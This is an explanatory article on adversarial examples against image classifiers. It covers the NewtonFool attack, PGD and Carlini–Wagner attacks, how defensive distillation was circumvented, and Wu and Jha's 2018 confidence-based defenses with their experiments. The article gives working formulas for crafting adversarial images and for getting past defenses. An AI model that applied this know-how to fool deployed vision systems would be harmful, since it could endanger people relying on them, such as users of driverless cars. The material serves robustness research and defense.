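# Somesh Jha and Xi Wu on confidence, manifolds and adversarial training, 2017–2018

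## Adversarial examples and the defenses known by 2017

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first noticed them in neural networks in 2013, and the changes were often too small for a person to see. Since then researchers have developed attacks, which find adversarial examples, and defenses, which train or wrap a model so that attacks fail. Somesh Jha is a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and Xi Wu worked with him there before joining Google. With colleagues at Wisconsin, they published an attack in 2017 and, in 2018, a study of whether a model's confidence can help defend it.

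### Classifiers, confidence and distance

An image classifier F takes a list of pixel values x and returns one probability for each class. Inside the network, the layers before the last produce a raw score for each class, called a logit and written Z(x)ᵢ for class i. The last layer, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the first class, and its confidence is the highest probability, 0.67, though a confident prediction can still be wrong. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018) write this confidence as ‖F(x)‖∞ in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*.

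Whether a change counts as slight depends on how one measures it. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, let Δ be the list of changes to them. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Δ₁² + … + Δₙ²), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, max |Δᵢ|. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, an attacker can move a value of 120 anywhere between 112 and 128, and can change every other value in the image by as much. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8/255 stays within the limit and gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a smaller ℓ2 distance, 1, but its ℓ∞ distance is also 1, far over the limit. The attack radius, η, is the largest change the attacker may make.

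Nearly all the experiments in this literature use two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST holds 70,000 black-and-white handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, and is much harder than MNIST. Most of the attacks are white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the network and all its weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

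### Two attacks that follow the gradient

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. The loss is usually cross-entropy, −log F(x)ᵧ for true class y. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which to change each one. The fast gradient sign method, an early attack, takes a single step of size η in that direction.

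Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps instead. It starts from a random image within the radius η of the original. It computes the gradient there, moves every pixel value by a fixed amount α up or down according to the gradient's sign, and then pulls back any value that has left the allowed range. It repeats this for a set number of steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here L is the loss and Π is the projection back into the allowed range. Suppose the random start moves the pixel with original value 120 and range 112 to 128 to 125. Steps of 2 take it to 127 and then 129, and the projection returns it to 128.

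PGD climbs the loss step by step, so it can get stuck on a low peak. To see how much this matters, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but at nearly the same loss. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. This is a reasonable conclusion, though they acknowledged that there could still be rare, much higher peaks that gradient steps do not reach.

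The other standard attack treats the radius as something to minimize and not as a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, pick a wrong class t and search for the change Δ that minimizes

‖Δ‖₂² + c · f(x + Δ), where f(x′) = max( largest logit among the other classes − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term penalizes a big change to the image, and the second penalizes an image that the network does not yet assign to t. The constant c sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. If c is too small, the image hardly changes, and if it is too large, the search takes the quickest route to t and changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that still yields an image the network assigns to t.

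The constant κ matters most for Wu and Jha's later work. Suppose class t has a logit of 3 and its best rival has 8, so that f is 5. With κ = 0, f stops falling once the two logits are equal, and the search finds an image that only just crosses the boundary. With κ = 20, f keeps falling until t leads by 20, which makes t about half a billion times as probable as its best rival. An attacker can therefore produce a confident mistake as easily as a hesitant one, though the image must change somewhat more. A defense that looks for low confidence to detect adversarial examples has to account for these confident mistakes.

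In the blog post *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, Carlini (2022) thought it had been right to base the evaluation of defenses on gradient descent, but that the paper's attack had too many components, each worth about 5%. He considered PGD better because it was simpler.

### The rise and fall of defensive distillation

Wu and Jha's first well-known work in the area was a defense. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), written with Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and Ananthram Swami, adapted a technique for compressing large networks into small ones. The technique uses a modified softmax that divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before taking exponentials. At T = 1 the logits 2, 1 and 0 give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, as before. At T = 100 they give 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330, which are almost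 equal.

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, runs it on the training images, and keeps its output probabilities as "soft labels". A second network of the same shape then trains on the soft labels at the same temperature. The defender sets the temperature back to 1 when using the second network. Defenders hoped that soft labels would keep this network from fitting the training data too closely and make it less sensitive to small changes in the input, leaving an attacker with only tiny gradients to follow.

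The team took 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tried to have each one classified as each of the nine wrong classes, using an attack that could alter at most 112 pixel values. The defense reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST result is the source of the often repeated "95% to 0.5%". Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points, and gradients shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰.

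That last figure turned out to explain the others. In July 2016 Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that a network trained at T = 100 learns logits about 100 times larger to compensate. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a distilled one. At T = 1 nothing offsets the extra size. Logits of 200, 100 and 0 give the third class a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores zero. The gradient rounds to zero in the same way, which leaves an attack that uses it with no direction to follow. The adversarial examples still existed, and Carlini and Wagner found them by dividing the logits by T again before computing the gradient and making two minor changes to the existing attack. They reached the wrong class they had chosen for 96.4%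 of MNIST images, changing 36 pixels on average.

In the same month Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method. But the stronger attack that Carlini and Wagner released in August, which works on logits and so avoids the rounding, succeeded on 100% of the images they tried from MNIST and CIFAR-10, whether they measured changes by the ℓ2 norm, the ℓ∞ norm or the number of changed pixels. Distillation only made the attack need slightly larger changes. On CIFAR-10 the average ℓ2 change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class rose from 0.33 to 0.60, which is still about a third of the ℓ2 size of a change of 8/255 in every pixel value. Raising the distillation temperature didn't help either, since the correlation between temperature and the size of the change needed on MNIST was −0.05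 across temperatures from 1 to 100.

Jha also co-wrote *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016), which got around the defense in a different way. He and his colleagues trained a substitute network on a target network's answers to chosen inputs, then computed adversarial examples on the substitute and sent them to the target. This works because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image that fools one network tends to fool another trained for the same task. The fast gradient sign method failed when they applied it directly to a distilled network but succeeded through the substitute, whatever the distillation temperature.

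The same paper named gradient masking as the underlying problem: a defense makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. By May 2017 two of distillation's inventors had accepted the diagnosis. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) wrote that distillation "can now be evaded" and proposed a revised version.

The episode mainly showed how defenses should be tested. The original experiments were sound as far as they went, but they used an attack that nobody had adapted to the defense. A fair test needs an adaptive attack, one designed against the whole defended system. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) observed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to refute a defense, so the defender has to show that no attack works. They also listed symptoms of gradient masking that a defender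 can check for: a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or an attack with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fails.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training takes a more direct approach: attack the network during training and teach it the right answers on the attacked images. Early versions used the fast gradient sign method for this, and the networks learned to handle that one kind of perturbation while staying open to PGD. Mądry and colleagues restated the goal as a single optimization problem:

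minimize over θ: E[ max over Δ in S of L(θ, x + Δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, S is the set of allowed changes (in this case, every change of ℓ∞ size at most η), and E is the average over images x with true labels y. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the allowed change that maximizes the loss for a given image and fixed weights. In the outer problem, the defender chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of training images, PGD perturbs every image, and an ordinary training step then adjusts the weights on the perturbed batch.

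The formula is appealing because a small value covers every allowed change, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet. But this guarantee depends on finding the inner maximum, and PGD can find a high loss without being able to certify that no higher one exists.

For CIFAR-10 they trained a large network against PGD with seven steps of size 2 and a radius of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. They then measured its accuracy under several attacks of the same radius.

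| Attack on the CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner loss, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |

Attacks with many steps do more damage than single-step attacks, and attacks computed on the network itself do more than attacks transferred from a copy, as expected when a defense does not mask gradients. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partly. The adversarially trained model was not among the seven, and it kept 47% accuracy under their attacks.

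Roughly 46% was a strong result for 2017, but an attacker could still get a wrong answer on more than half of the test images. The robust model was also less accurate on ordinary images, where the same architecture reached 95.2% with normal training. Training against ℓ∞ changes gave only limited protection against other kinds of changes. Still, the model's robustness had held up, and Wu, Jha and their colleagues built their 2018 study on it.

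### The manifold assumption

The manifold assumption comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. Unlabeled data can help only if its shape is related to the labels, and the assumption describes one such relation. As Wu and colleagues state it, natural data points of different classes lie on or near separate low-dimensional manifolds. A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly curved, inside a larger space. A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, but most points in that space are noise. Photographs of cats differ from one another in far fewer ways, such as pose, lighting and fur, so they should lie on or near a surface of far fewer dimensions.

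Two classes can be drawn as dots along two crescents that curve around each other without touching. The upper crescent represents cats and the lower one dogs, and only one dot on each is labeled. Giving every dot the label of the nearest labeled dot mislabels some dots at the tips, where one crescent reaches into the hollow of the other. If labels instead spread from each dot to its neighbors, both crescents are labeled correctly, because a blank gap separates them.

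In this picture, an adversarial example is a cat dot that someone has nudged off its crescent into the gap, where the classifier labels it a dog. An ideal classifier would be confident along the crescents and unsure between them, so its low confidence would reveal the nudged dot. But the assumption is about the data and doesn't ensure that a trained network behaves this way. The distilled networks of 2015 assigned a probability of almost exactly 1 to their answer for nearly any input.

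## The 2017 attack paper: NewtonFool and measures of image quality

Jang, Wu and Jha (2017) presented *Objective Metrics and Gradient Descent Algorithms for Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* at the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference. It proposes an attack and a way to judge the images that attacks produce. The three were concerned with settings such as driverless cars and aviation, where an adversary could do serious harm. Their attack, NewtonFool, is a white-box attack. It is untargeted, meaning that the attacker will accept any wrong answer.

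### How NewtonFool chooses its steps

The attacker starts from an image x that the network assigns to class y and tries to lower F_y, the probability of that class. For a small change d, a linear approximation predicts the new probability:

F_y(x + d) ≈ F_y(x) + ∇F_y(x) · d

The last term multiplies each pixel's change by that pixel's entry in the gradient and adds up the products. Suppose the attacker wants the probability to fall by r. Many different changes would do this, according to the approximation, and the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm points straight down the gradient:

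d = −r ∇F_y / ‖∇F_y‖₂²

With this d, the approximation falls by exactly r. The step has length r / ‖∇F_y‖₂, so a smaller gradient means the attacker has to move further for the same fall.

The attacker also needs a target level for F_y. With K classes, the highest probability is always at least 1/K, so if F_y drops below 1/K, another class must have a higher probability and the network no longer predicts y. To aim directly for 1/K, the attacker would set r = F_y − 1/K. This is Newton's method for solving F_y(x) = 1/K (solve the linear approximation, move to the solution, repeat), which presumably explains the attack's name.

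A pure Newton step can be absurdly long, though. If a ten-class network gives y a probability of 0.999 and the gradient has a norm of 0.001, the step has a length of 0.899 / 0.001 = 899. A typical MNIST digit has an ℓ2 norm of only about 10, and the linear approximation is worthless at such a distance. NewtonFool therefore limits r. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, give the rule in their guide to an open-source library from IBM. With s for the constant that sets the attack's strength, it reads:

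r = min{ s · ‖x‖₂ · ‖∇F_y‖₂ , F_y − 1/K }

Here x is the original image. When the first term is the smaller, dividing it by ‖∇F_y‖₂ gives a step of length s · ‖x‖₂, however flat the gradient is. With s = 0.01, no downhill step moves the image by more than 1% of its own norm. The second term takes over near 1/K and shortens the steps, as in these cases with K = 10, ‖x‖₂ = 10 and s = 0.01:

| F_y | ‖∇F_y‖₂ | First term | Second term | r | Step length |
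|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.899 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.08 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.01, uphill |

At F_y = 0.9, the attacker moves the image by 0.1 and expects the probability to fall to 0.7. At F_y = 0.08, the probability is already below 1/K, so r is negative and the step raises the probability back toward 0.1. The formula given by Nicolae and colleagues uses the smaller of the two terms, which is the second when F_y is close to 1/K. Their description reverses this, saying that the second term dominates while F_y is above 1/K and the first takes over near that level.

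In the toolbox's version, the attack runs for a fixed number of steps, clipping pixel values to the valid range after each one, and doesn't check whether the predicted class has changed. The prediction will usually change long before F_y reaches 1/K. With ten classes, for example, it has already changed if the original class has a probability of 0.45 and another class has 0.46, so lowering the original class's probability to 0.1 alters the image more than necessary. An attacker who wants a small change would do better to stop as soon as the prediction is wrong.

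### NewtonFool beside PGD and DeepFool

NewtonFool is closer to PGD than its formula suggests. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, −log F_y, is −∇F_y / F_y, so raising the loss and lowering the probability mean moving the input in the same direction. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, takes steps of fixed size and stays within the radius η, whereas NewtonFool uses the full gradient, adjusts its step size and has no radius. Vakanski (2024), in *Evasion Attacks against White-box Machine Learning Models*, a university course lecture, also describes it as similar to PGD but with an adaptive step size. That seems fair, and it makes NewtonFool a modest variation on gradient descent.

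Defensive distillation shrank gradients enormously, but a tiny gradient doesn't shorten NewtonFool's steps, because the cap sets their length to s · ‖x‖₂. The cap stops helping once the gradient rounds to zero, as it did in distilled networks, because the formula then divides zero by zero. Unlike the Carlini–Wagner attack, NewtonFool is exposed to this problem because it works on probabilities.

DeepFool, an untargeted attack from 2015, also works on logits. It looks for the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer switches from one class to another. For each class k other than y, it estimates the distance to that boundary as

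|Z_k − Z_y| / ‖∇Z_k − ∇Z_y‖₂

The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator is how fast the gap can close as the image changes. Suppose y has a logit of 5. Class A has a logit of 3 and a denominator of 4, so its boundary is at a distance of 0.5. Class B has a logit of 1 but a denominator of 10, so its boundary is nearer, at 0.4. DeepFool steps toward B, recomputes all the distances from the new image, and repeats until the predicted class changes. It then scales up the total change slightly so that the image is clearly over the boundary.

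Both attacks solve a linear approximation and move to the solution. DeepFool solves for the nearest point where another class scores as high as y, which is what an attacker needs to keep the change small. NewtonFool lowers y's probability, regardless of which class gains, so it needs the gradient of only one output per step. DeepFool needs one for every class, or ten on CIFAR-10.

Attacks this fast can be weaker than slower ones. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), DeepFool took under a minute on 500 CIFAR-10 test images with a single GPU, but it was the weakest of the four attacks compared. The Carlini–Wagner attack took 55 hours in total, and PGD took about 18 hours for each radius. Both were given unusually large amounts of computation, so the difference in running time is smaller in ordinary use. NewtonFool was not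 among the four, but it also follows local linear approximations from a single starting point, and a failed NewtonFool run is as weak as a failed DeepFool run as evidence that no adversarial example exists.

NewtonFool also gives the attacker no control over how confident the network is in its wrong answer. When F_y reaches 0.1 in a ten-class network, the remaining 0.9 may be almost entirely on one other class or split evenly among the other nine at 0.1 each. An attacker who has to get past a confidence check needs it concentrated on one class, and the Carlini–Wagner attack lets the attacker require this through the constant κ.

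### Measuring more than the size of a change

Norms depend on how much the pixel values change, but not on the pattern of the changes. Brightening every pixel of a plain gray 28-by-28 image by 0.05 only makes the image slightly lighter. Raising and lowering alternate pixels by 0.05 in a checkerboard pattern covers it with a texture. Both changes have an ℓ∞ norm of 0.05 and an ℓ2 norm of 1.4.

Jang and colleagues built a measure of image quality from existing computer-vision algorithms to detect such differences. The abstract in the conference program mentions only edge detectors, while the published abstract refers more broadly to a few algorithms. Khormali, Nyang and Mohaisen (2020) applied the idea in *Generating Adversarial Examples with an Optimized Quality*, using three measures.

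The Canny edge detector finds lines where brightness changes sharply. It blurs the image to remove noise, computes how steeply brightness changes at each pixel, and thins each edge to its steepest points. It then applies two thresholds, keeping strong edges and weaker ones connected to them. Khormali and colleagues count the edges before and after an attack and take the difference. The checkerboard pattern could add edges, while uniform brightening would add none. The count can miss a change if one edge disappears and another appears elsewhere.

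The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry the rough shapes, and high-frequency waves carry edges and fine detail. Khormali and colleagues transform the difference between the original and the altered image, then take the ℓ2 norm. By Parseval's theorem, this norm over all frequencies is a fixed multiple of the ordinary ℓ2 norm, so it adds information only if some frequencies are measured separately. They write that they include the lower frequencies, where a change to the overall shape would appear.

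A histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, describes local shape. The algorithm divides an image into small cells, here 8 by 8 pixels, and records the strength of the edges in each cell in each of nine directions. It then normalizes the results across neighboring cells to make them less sensitive to lighting. Engineers have used HOG mainly to detect pedestrians. The distance between the HOG descriptions of the original and attacked images indicates how much the attack has disturbed the shapes.

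### Building quality into the attack

The 2017 paper measured image quality only after an attack had finished. Khormali and colleagues objected that this gives the attacker no control over quality, and they included the three measures in what their attack minimizes. They argued that quality matters even when no person looks at the image, because an automated system, such as a self-driving car's, might reject poor images before classifying them.

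Their attack first ranks pixels by their influence on the network's output and keeps fewer than about 10% of them. It then searches for new values for those pixels with particle swarm optimization, which needs no gradients. The search runs for up to 200 rounds and moves 300 candidate changes toward the best solutions found so far. Each candidate's score is a weighted sum of the size of the change and the three quality measures.

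They also ran the attack with the quality weights set to zero and compared it with five established attacks. On CIFAR-10, the average differences from the original images were as follows (lower is better):

| Attack | ℓ2 change | Edge count | Fourier | HOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 11.4 | 15.06 | 230.35 | 2.58 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 8.9 | 9.48 | 127.9 | 2.04 |
| PGD | 4.6 | 7.45 | 84.88 | 1.95 |
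| Momentum iterative method | 3.1 | 5.49 | 81.5 | 1.84 |
| Saliency-map attack | 2.9 | 7.65 | 79.79 | 1.78 |
| Particle swarm, no quality terms | 3.1 | 5.06 | 56.24 | 1.53 |

The Fourier and HOG columns rank the five established attacks in the same order as the ℓ2 norm. Only the edge count gives a different order. The saliency-map attack, which makes large changes to a few pixels, has the smallest ℓ2 change of all but disturbs more edges than PGD. On this evidence, edge detection adds some information beyond the ℓ2 norm, and the other two measures add much less.

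Khormali and colleagues report that turning on the quality terms improved all three measures but slightly lowered the success rate on high-resolution images. Their comparison with other attacks is less convincing. In their tests, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average ℓ2 change of 8.9 to reach any wrong class, about 27 times the 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner reported for the harder task of reaching a randomly chosen one. The networks differed, but a gap that large suggests that the Carlini–Wagner attack was run with poor settings.

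### What became of NewtonFool

Jang and colleagues reported that NewtonFool performed well compared with existing algorithms. Such claims are hard to interpret. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out that each new attack seems to beat its predecessors, but that researchers use different set-ups, settings and numbers of calls to the network. They built a benchmark, AttackBench, to compare attacks under the same conditions.

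NewtonFool remains easy to run. It was one of 18 attacks in version 1.0.0 of IBM's toolbox, and Foolbox, another widely used attack library, has its own implementation. Vakanski still taught it in 2024, but only in two lines near the end of a lecture mostly about other attacks. Researchers seem to rely on it much less when they test defenses. For example, Khormali and colleagues cite NewtonFool and borrow the paper's idea about image quality, but leave the attack out of their experiments.

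One likely reason is that NewtonFool doesn't fit either of the usual tests. It doesn't stay within a fixed radius, as PGD does, or search for the smallest change, as the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool do.

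## The 2018 confidence paper: its theorem, two defenses and experiments

Wu, Jang, Lingjiao Chen and Jha posted their study of confidence online in November 2017 and revised it twice. The January revision (Wu, Jang and colleagues, 2018) still had the title *The Manifold Assumption and Defenses Against Adversarial Perturbations*. Jiefeng Chen joined them for the final version, which they presented that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning under a new title about adversarial training. Their argument, which had started from what an ideal classifier would look like, now started from what adversarial training optimizes.

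### From manifolds to separated regions

It is hard to test whether a model is confident only on or near the manifolds, because nobody knows exactly where, for example, the manifold of cat photographs lies. Wu and colleagues therefore settled on a weaker requirement, that the regions where a model is confident in different classes should be well separated.

Their strict version takes all the inputs to which the model gives class A a probability of at least p, and all those to which it gives class B at least p, and requires the two sets to be at least δ apart, for every pair of classes. This covers every possible input, so two confident regions that touch somewhere in pure noise would violate it, even if no photograph lies nearby. Wu and colleagues also knew of no way to train a model to satisfy it. The version they used looks only at the neighborhoods of images x, with true labels y, drawn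 from the data. A model has (p, q, δ)-separation if

Pr[ some x′ within δ of x has F(x′)ₖ ≥ p for a wrong class k ] ≤ q

With (0.9, 0.2, 0.03)-separation, for example, at least 80% of images have no wrong prediction of confidence 0.9 or more within a distance of 0.03, but they may still have wrong predictions of confidence 0.6 within that distance.

The definition does not limit confidence far from the data. Networks can be highly confident about random noise, which Wu and colleagues found unsurprising because ordinary training does nothing to discourage it. Separation also does not make a classifier accurate. They imagined a classifier that gives the right label with confidence 1 on each training image and equal probabilities to all classes everywhere else. Its confident regions are as far apart as the training images, but it has learned nothing that helps it classify new images.

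### Why adversarial training limits confident mistakes

Proposition 1, the paper's main theorem, connects separation to the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues. The worst-case risk, ε, is the average over images of the highest loss that an attacker can cause within radius δ.

Suppose the network gives some wrong class a probability of at least p at a point x′ near an image x. The true class then gets at most 1 − p, so the cross-entropy loss at x′ is at least −log(1 − p). The worst-case loss for x is at least as high, which for p = 0.9 means at least 2.30 (using natural logarithms).

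Only a limited share of images can have a loss that high if the average is small. Losses are never negative, so with an average of 0.5, at most 0.5 / 2.30, or 22%, of images can reach 2.30. Any more would push the average above 0.5 by themselves. This is Markov's inequality, and in general it gives

Pr[ a wrong prediction of confidence p or more lies within δ of x ] ≤ ε / (−log(1 − p))

The model therefore has (p, q, δ)-separation with q equal to the right-hand side. For ε = 0.5:

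| Confidence p | −log(1 − p) | Bound on the share of images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.11 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0.05 |

The bound goes to zero as p approaches 1, but slowly. Halving it means squaring 1 − p, for example from 0.01 to 0.0001.

The bound for p = 0.5 also covers every wrong prediction, whatever its confidence, because a network that misclassifies an input gives the true class a probability of at most 0.5. Wu and colleagues pointed out in January that this bound is the best possible without further assumptions. For example, a model could have a risk of 0.5 if it were barely wrong at some point near each of 72% of the images and perfect around the rest. Adversarial training therefore limits high-confidence mistakes more tightly than low-confidence ones, which is the reason for using confidence to tell right predictions from wrong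 ones. Wu and colleagues expected many low-confidence mistakes to remain, because a low-dimensional manifold has a large volume of space around it.

At the conference, Wu and colleagues stated the theorem for a large family of loss functions. The same argument works for any nonnegative loss that grows without limit as the probability of the true class goes to zero.

The theorem doesn't establish that correct predictions are confident. A classifier could give the right class a probability of 0.61 on every image and at every nearby point. Its loss, and therefore ε, would be 0.5, and it would never make a mistake. But a defender who trusted only predictions with confidence of at least 0.9 would reject every image.

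The theorem also assumes a low risk. The risk is an average over all the images that could occur, while training uses a finite sample and relies on PGD to find the worst perturbations. A CIFAR-10 network in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) correctly classified all of its training images under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. Training for longer can increase the test error. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), the error on attacked CIFAR-10 test images ended 8.2 percentage points above its lowest value during training.

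Wu and colleagues acknowledged that training only approximates the objective, and they expected ε to be at best "somewhat small". They didn't measure it, but results from Mądry and colleagues imply a lower bound. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the network misclassified 54.2% of test images, each with a loss of at least 0.69, so ε must be at least about 0.38. The theorem's bound on mistakes of confidence 0.9 is therefore at least 16% for this network, and probably considerably higher.

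### Testing separation on a trained network

A direct test was therefore more informative than the bound. Wu and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained against changes of up to 8/255, along with an ordinarily trained version. For each of 300 random test images, they used a modified Carlini–Wagner attack to search within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.030 for a wrong prediction with confidence of at least 0.9. The attack found one for 26 images with the adversarially trained network and for 277 with the ordinary one.

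To allow for sampling error, they used Chebyshev's inequality, which gave a margin of 10 percentage points at 90% certainty. They therefore concluded that the true rate was at most 18.7% for the adversarially trained network and at least 82.3% for the ordinary one.

The difference between the networks is large enough that most objections wouldn't overturn it, but the 18.7% isn't a true upper limit. The margin accounts for an unlucky choice of images, but not for confident mistakes that the attack failed to find. The attack clearly missed some, because in their next experiment a different attack found mistakes of the same confidence, at the same radius, for 29.7% of the images that this network classified correctly.

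### Rejecting uncertain inputs

That experiment tested the simpler of the two defenses, which declines to classify any input with confidence below a threshold p. Wu and colleagues sampled 1,000 test images that the network classified correctly. For each image and each wrong class, they ran PGD with 100 steps from 10 random starts to make the network as confident as possible in that class, then kept the most confident mistake. This is a sensible adaptive attack, since high confidence is all an attacker needs to get past the threshold. These are selected results for the adversarially trained network:

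| Attack radius η | Threshold p | Images with a wrong prediction, no rejection | Images with a wrong prediction, with rejection | Natural images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.90 | 11% | 2.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.010 | 0.95 | 11% | 1.1% | 82.5% |
| 0.010 | 0.99 | 11% | 0.0% | 72.6% |
| 0.015 | 0.95 | 14% | 2.9% | 85.6% |
| 0.020 | 0.90 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.020 | 0.99 | 21.7% | 3.8% | 75.4% |
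| 0.030 | 0.90 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.030 | 0.99 | 34.7% | 16.0% | 76.5% |

At a radius of 0.010, a threshold of 0.95 removes nine out of ten successful attacks. At 0.030, a threshold of 0.90 removes only one in seven. Raising the threshold to 0.99 removes just over half, but the network then refuses nearly a quarter of the unattacked images that it would have classified correctly. (The share of natural images kept should not depend on the attack radius. It varies a little at a given threshold, presumably because each radius had its own sample.)

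Filtering by confidence barely helped the ordinary network. Even at the smallest radius, PGD fooled it on 99.3% of images, and a confidence threshold of 0.99 lowered this only to 98.9%. Adversarial training made confidence informative, as the theorem predicted, but only close to the original image.

If the network keeps 82.5% of its correct predictions on ordinary test images, rejection lowers the share of those images it answers correctly from 87.3% to about 72%. The table also leaves out attacks that push a correct prediction below the threshold. For a driverless car, rejecting an image of a road sign could be nearly as bad as misreading it.

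The attack also seems to have missed some mistakes, so the rates in the table are best read as minimums. It fooled the network on 34.7% of correctly classified images at a radius of 0.030. But the results of Mądry and colleagues imply that PGD with a fifth as many steps fooled the same network on at least 47% of such images. Their radius of 8/255 was only about 5% larger, which is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

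### Searching for a more confident neighbor

Rejection gives up on uncertain inputs. The other defense, Highly Confident Near Neighbor (HCNN), tries to recover the right answer by moving the input to a nearby point where the network is more confident. For an input x and a search radius ξ, it looks for the point z within ξ of x that maximizes

‖F(z)‖∞ − λ · |z − x|

and returns the network's prediction at z. The constant λ sets a penalty for moving far. With λ = 0 there is no penalty inside the radius, and HCNN becomes Most Confident Neighbor (MCN), the version that Wu and colleagues tested. The January paper also had a variant that looked for the nearest point whose confidence reached a fixed level.

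For each class, the defender changes the image to raise that class's probability as far as possible within ξ, which gives ten candidate images on CIFAR-10. The defender then keeps the candidate with the highest confidence. If the "cat" search reaches a confidence of 0.97 and the "dog" search only 0.90, MCN returns "cat". Each search is a targeted attack, so the defender can use the attacker's tools. The experiments used 500 steps of PGD for each label, or 5,000 gradient computations to classify one image. Wu and colleagues suggested a faster approximation that replaces the ten searches for high confidence with a single search that minimizes entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread.

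The defender can't search arbitrarily far. The attacker has already moved the image by up to η and the search moves it by up to ξ, so the final point may be η + ξ from the original. The separation guarantee holds only within δ, which gives the condition

η + ξ ≤ δ

A network trained with δ = 0.03 can therefore use a search radius of 0.015 against attacks of size 0.015, but the guarantee does not cover any search against attacks of size 0.03.

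Proposition 3 describes when MCN works. It applies to an image with no wrong prediction of confidence p within δ, provided that every attacked version of the image has some point within ξ where the network gives the correct class a probability of at least p. The search then ends at a point of confidence p or more. That point lies within δ of the original image, so its prediction must be correct, and the wrong classes share a probability of at most 1 − p. MCN therefore turns (p, q, δ)-separation into (1 − p, q, η)-separation. For p = 0.9, no attack of size η on such an image can give any wrong class a probability as high as 0.1.

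The proof depends mainly on the assumption that the search area contains a point that the network classifies correctly and with confidence, which Proposition 1 doesn't establish. The assumption is more plausible when ξ is at least as large as η, because the search area then includes the original image, and the network only needs to be confident there. The rejection results suggest that it is for most images but not all. Its confidence fell below a threshold of 0.90 on 10% to 13% of the unattacked images that it classified correctly. The proof also requires the search to find the most confident point, which PGD may miss.

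### What the search achieved

To test MCN, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified test images and used 1,000 steps of PGD to push each one toward each of the nine wrong classes. This gave 9,000 attacked inputs for each radius. At η = ξ = 0.010, the attack changed the base network's prediction for 352 of them. MCN corrected 94 of these but introduced 27 new errors among the other 8,648. At 0.015, it corrected 114 of the 469 changed predictions and introduced 20 new errors.

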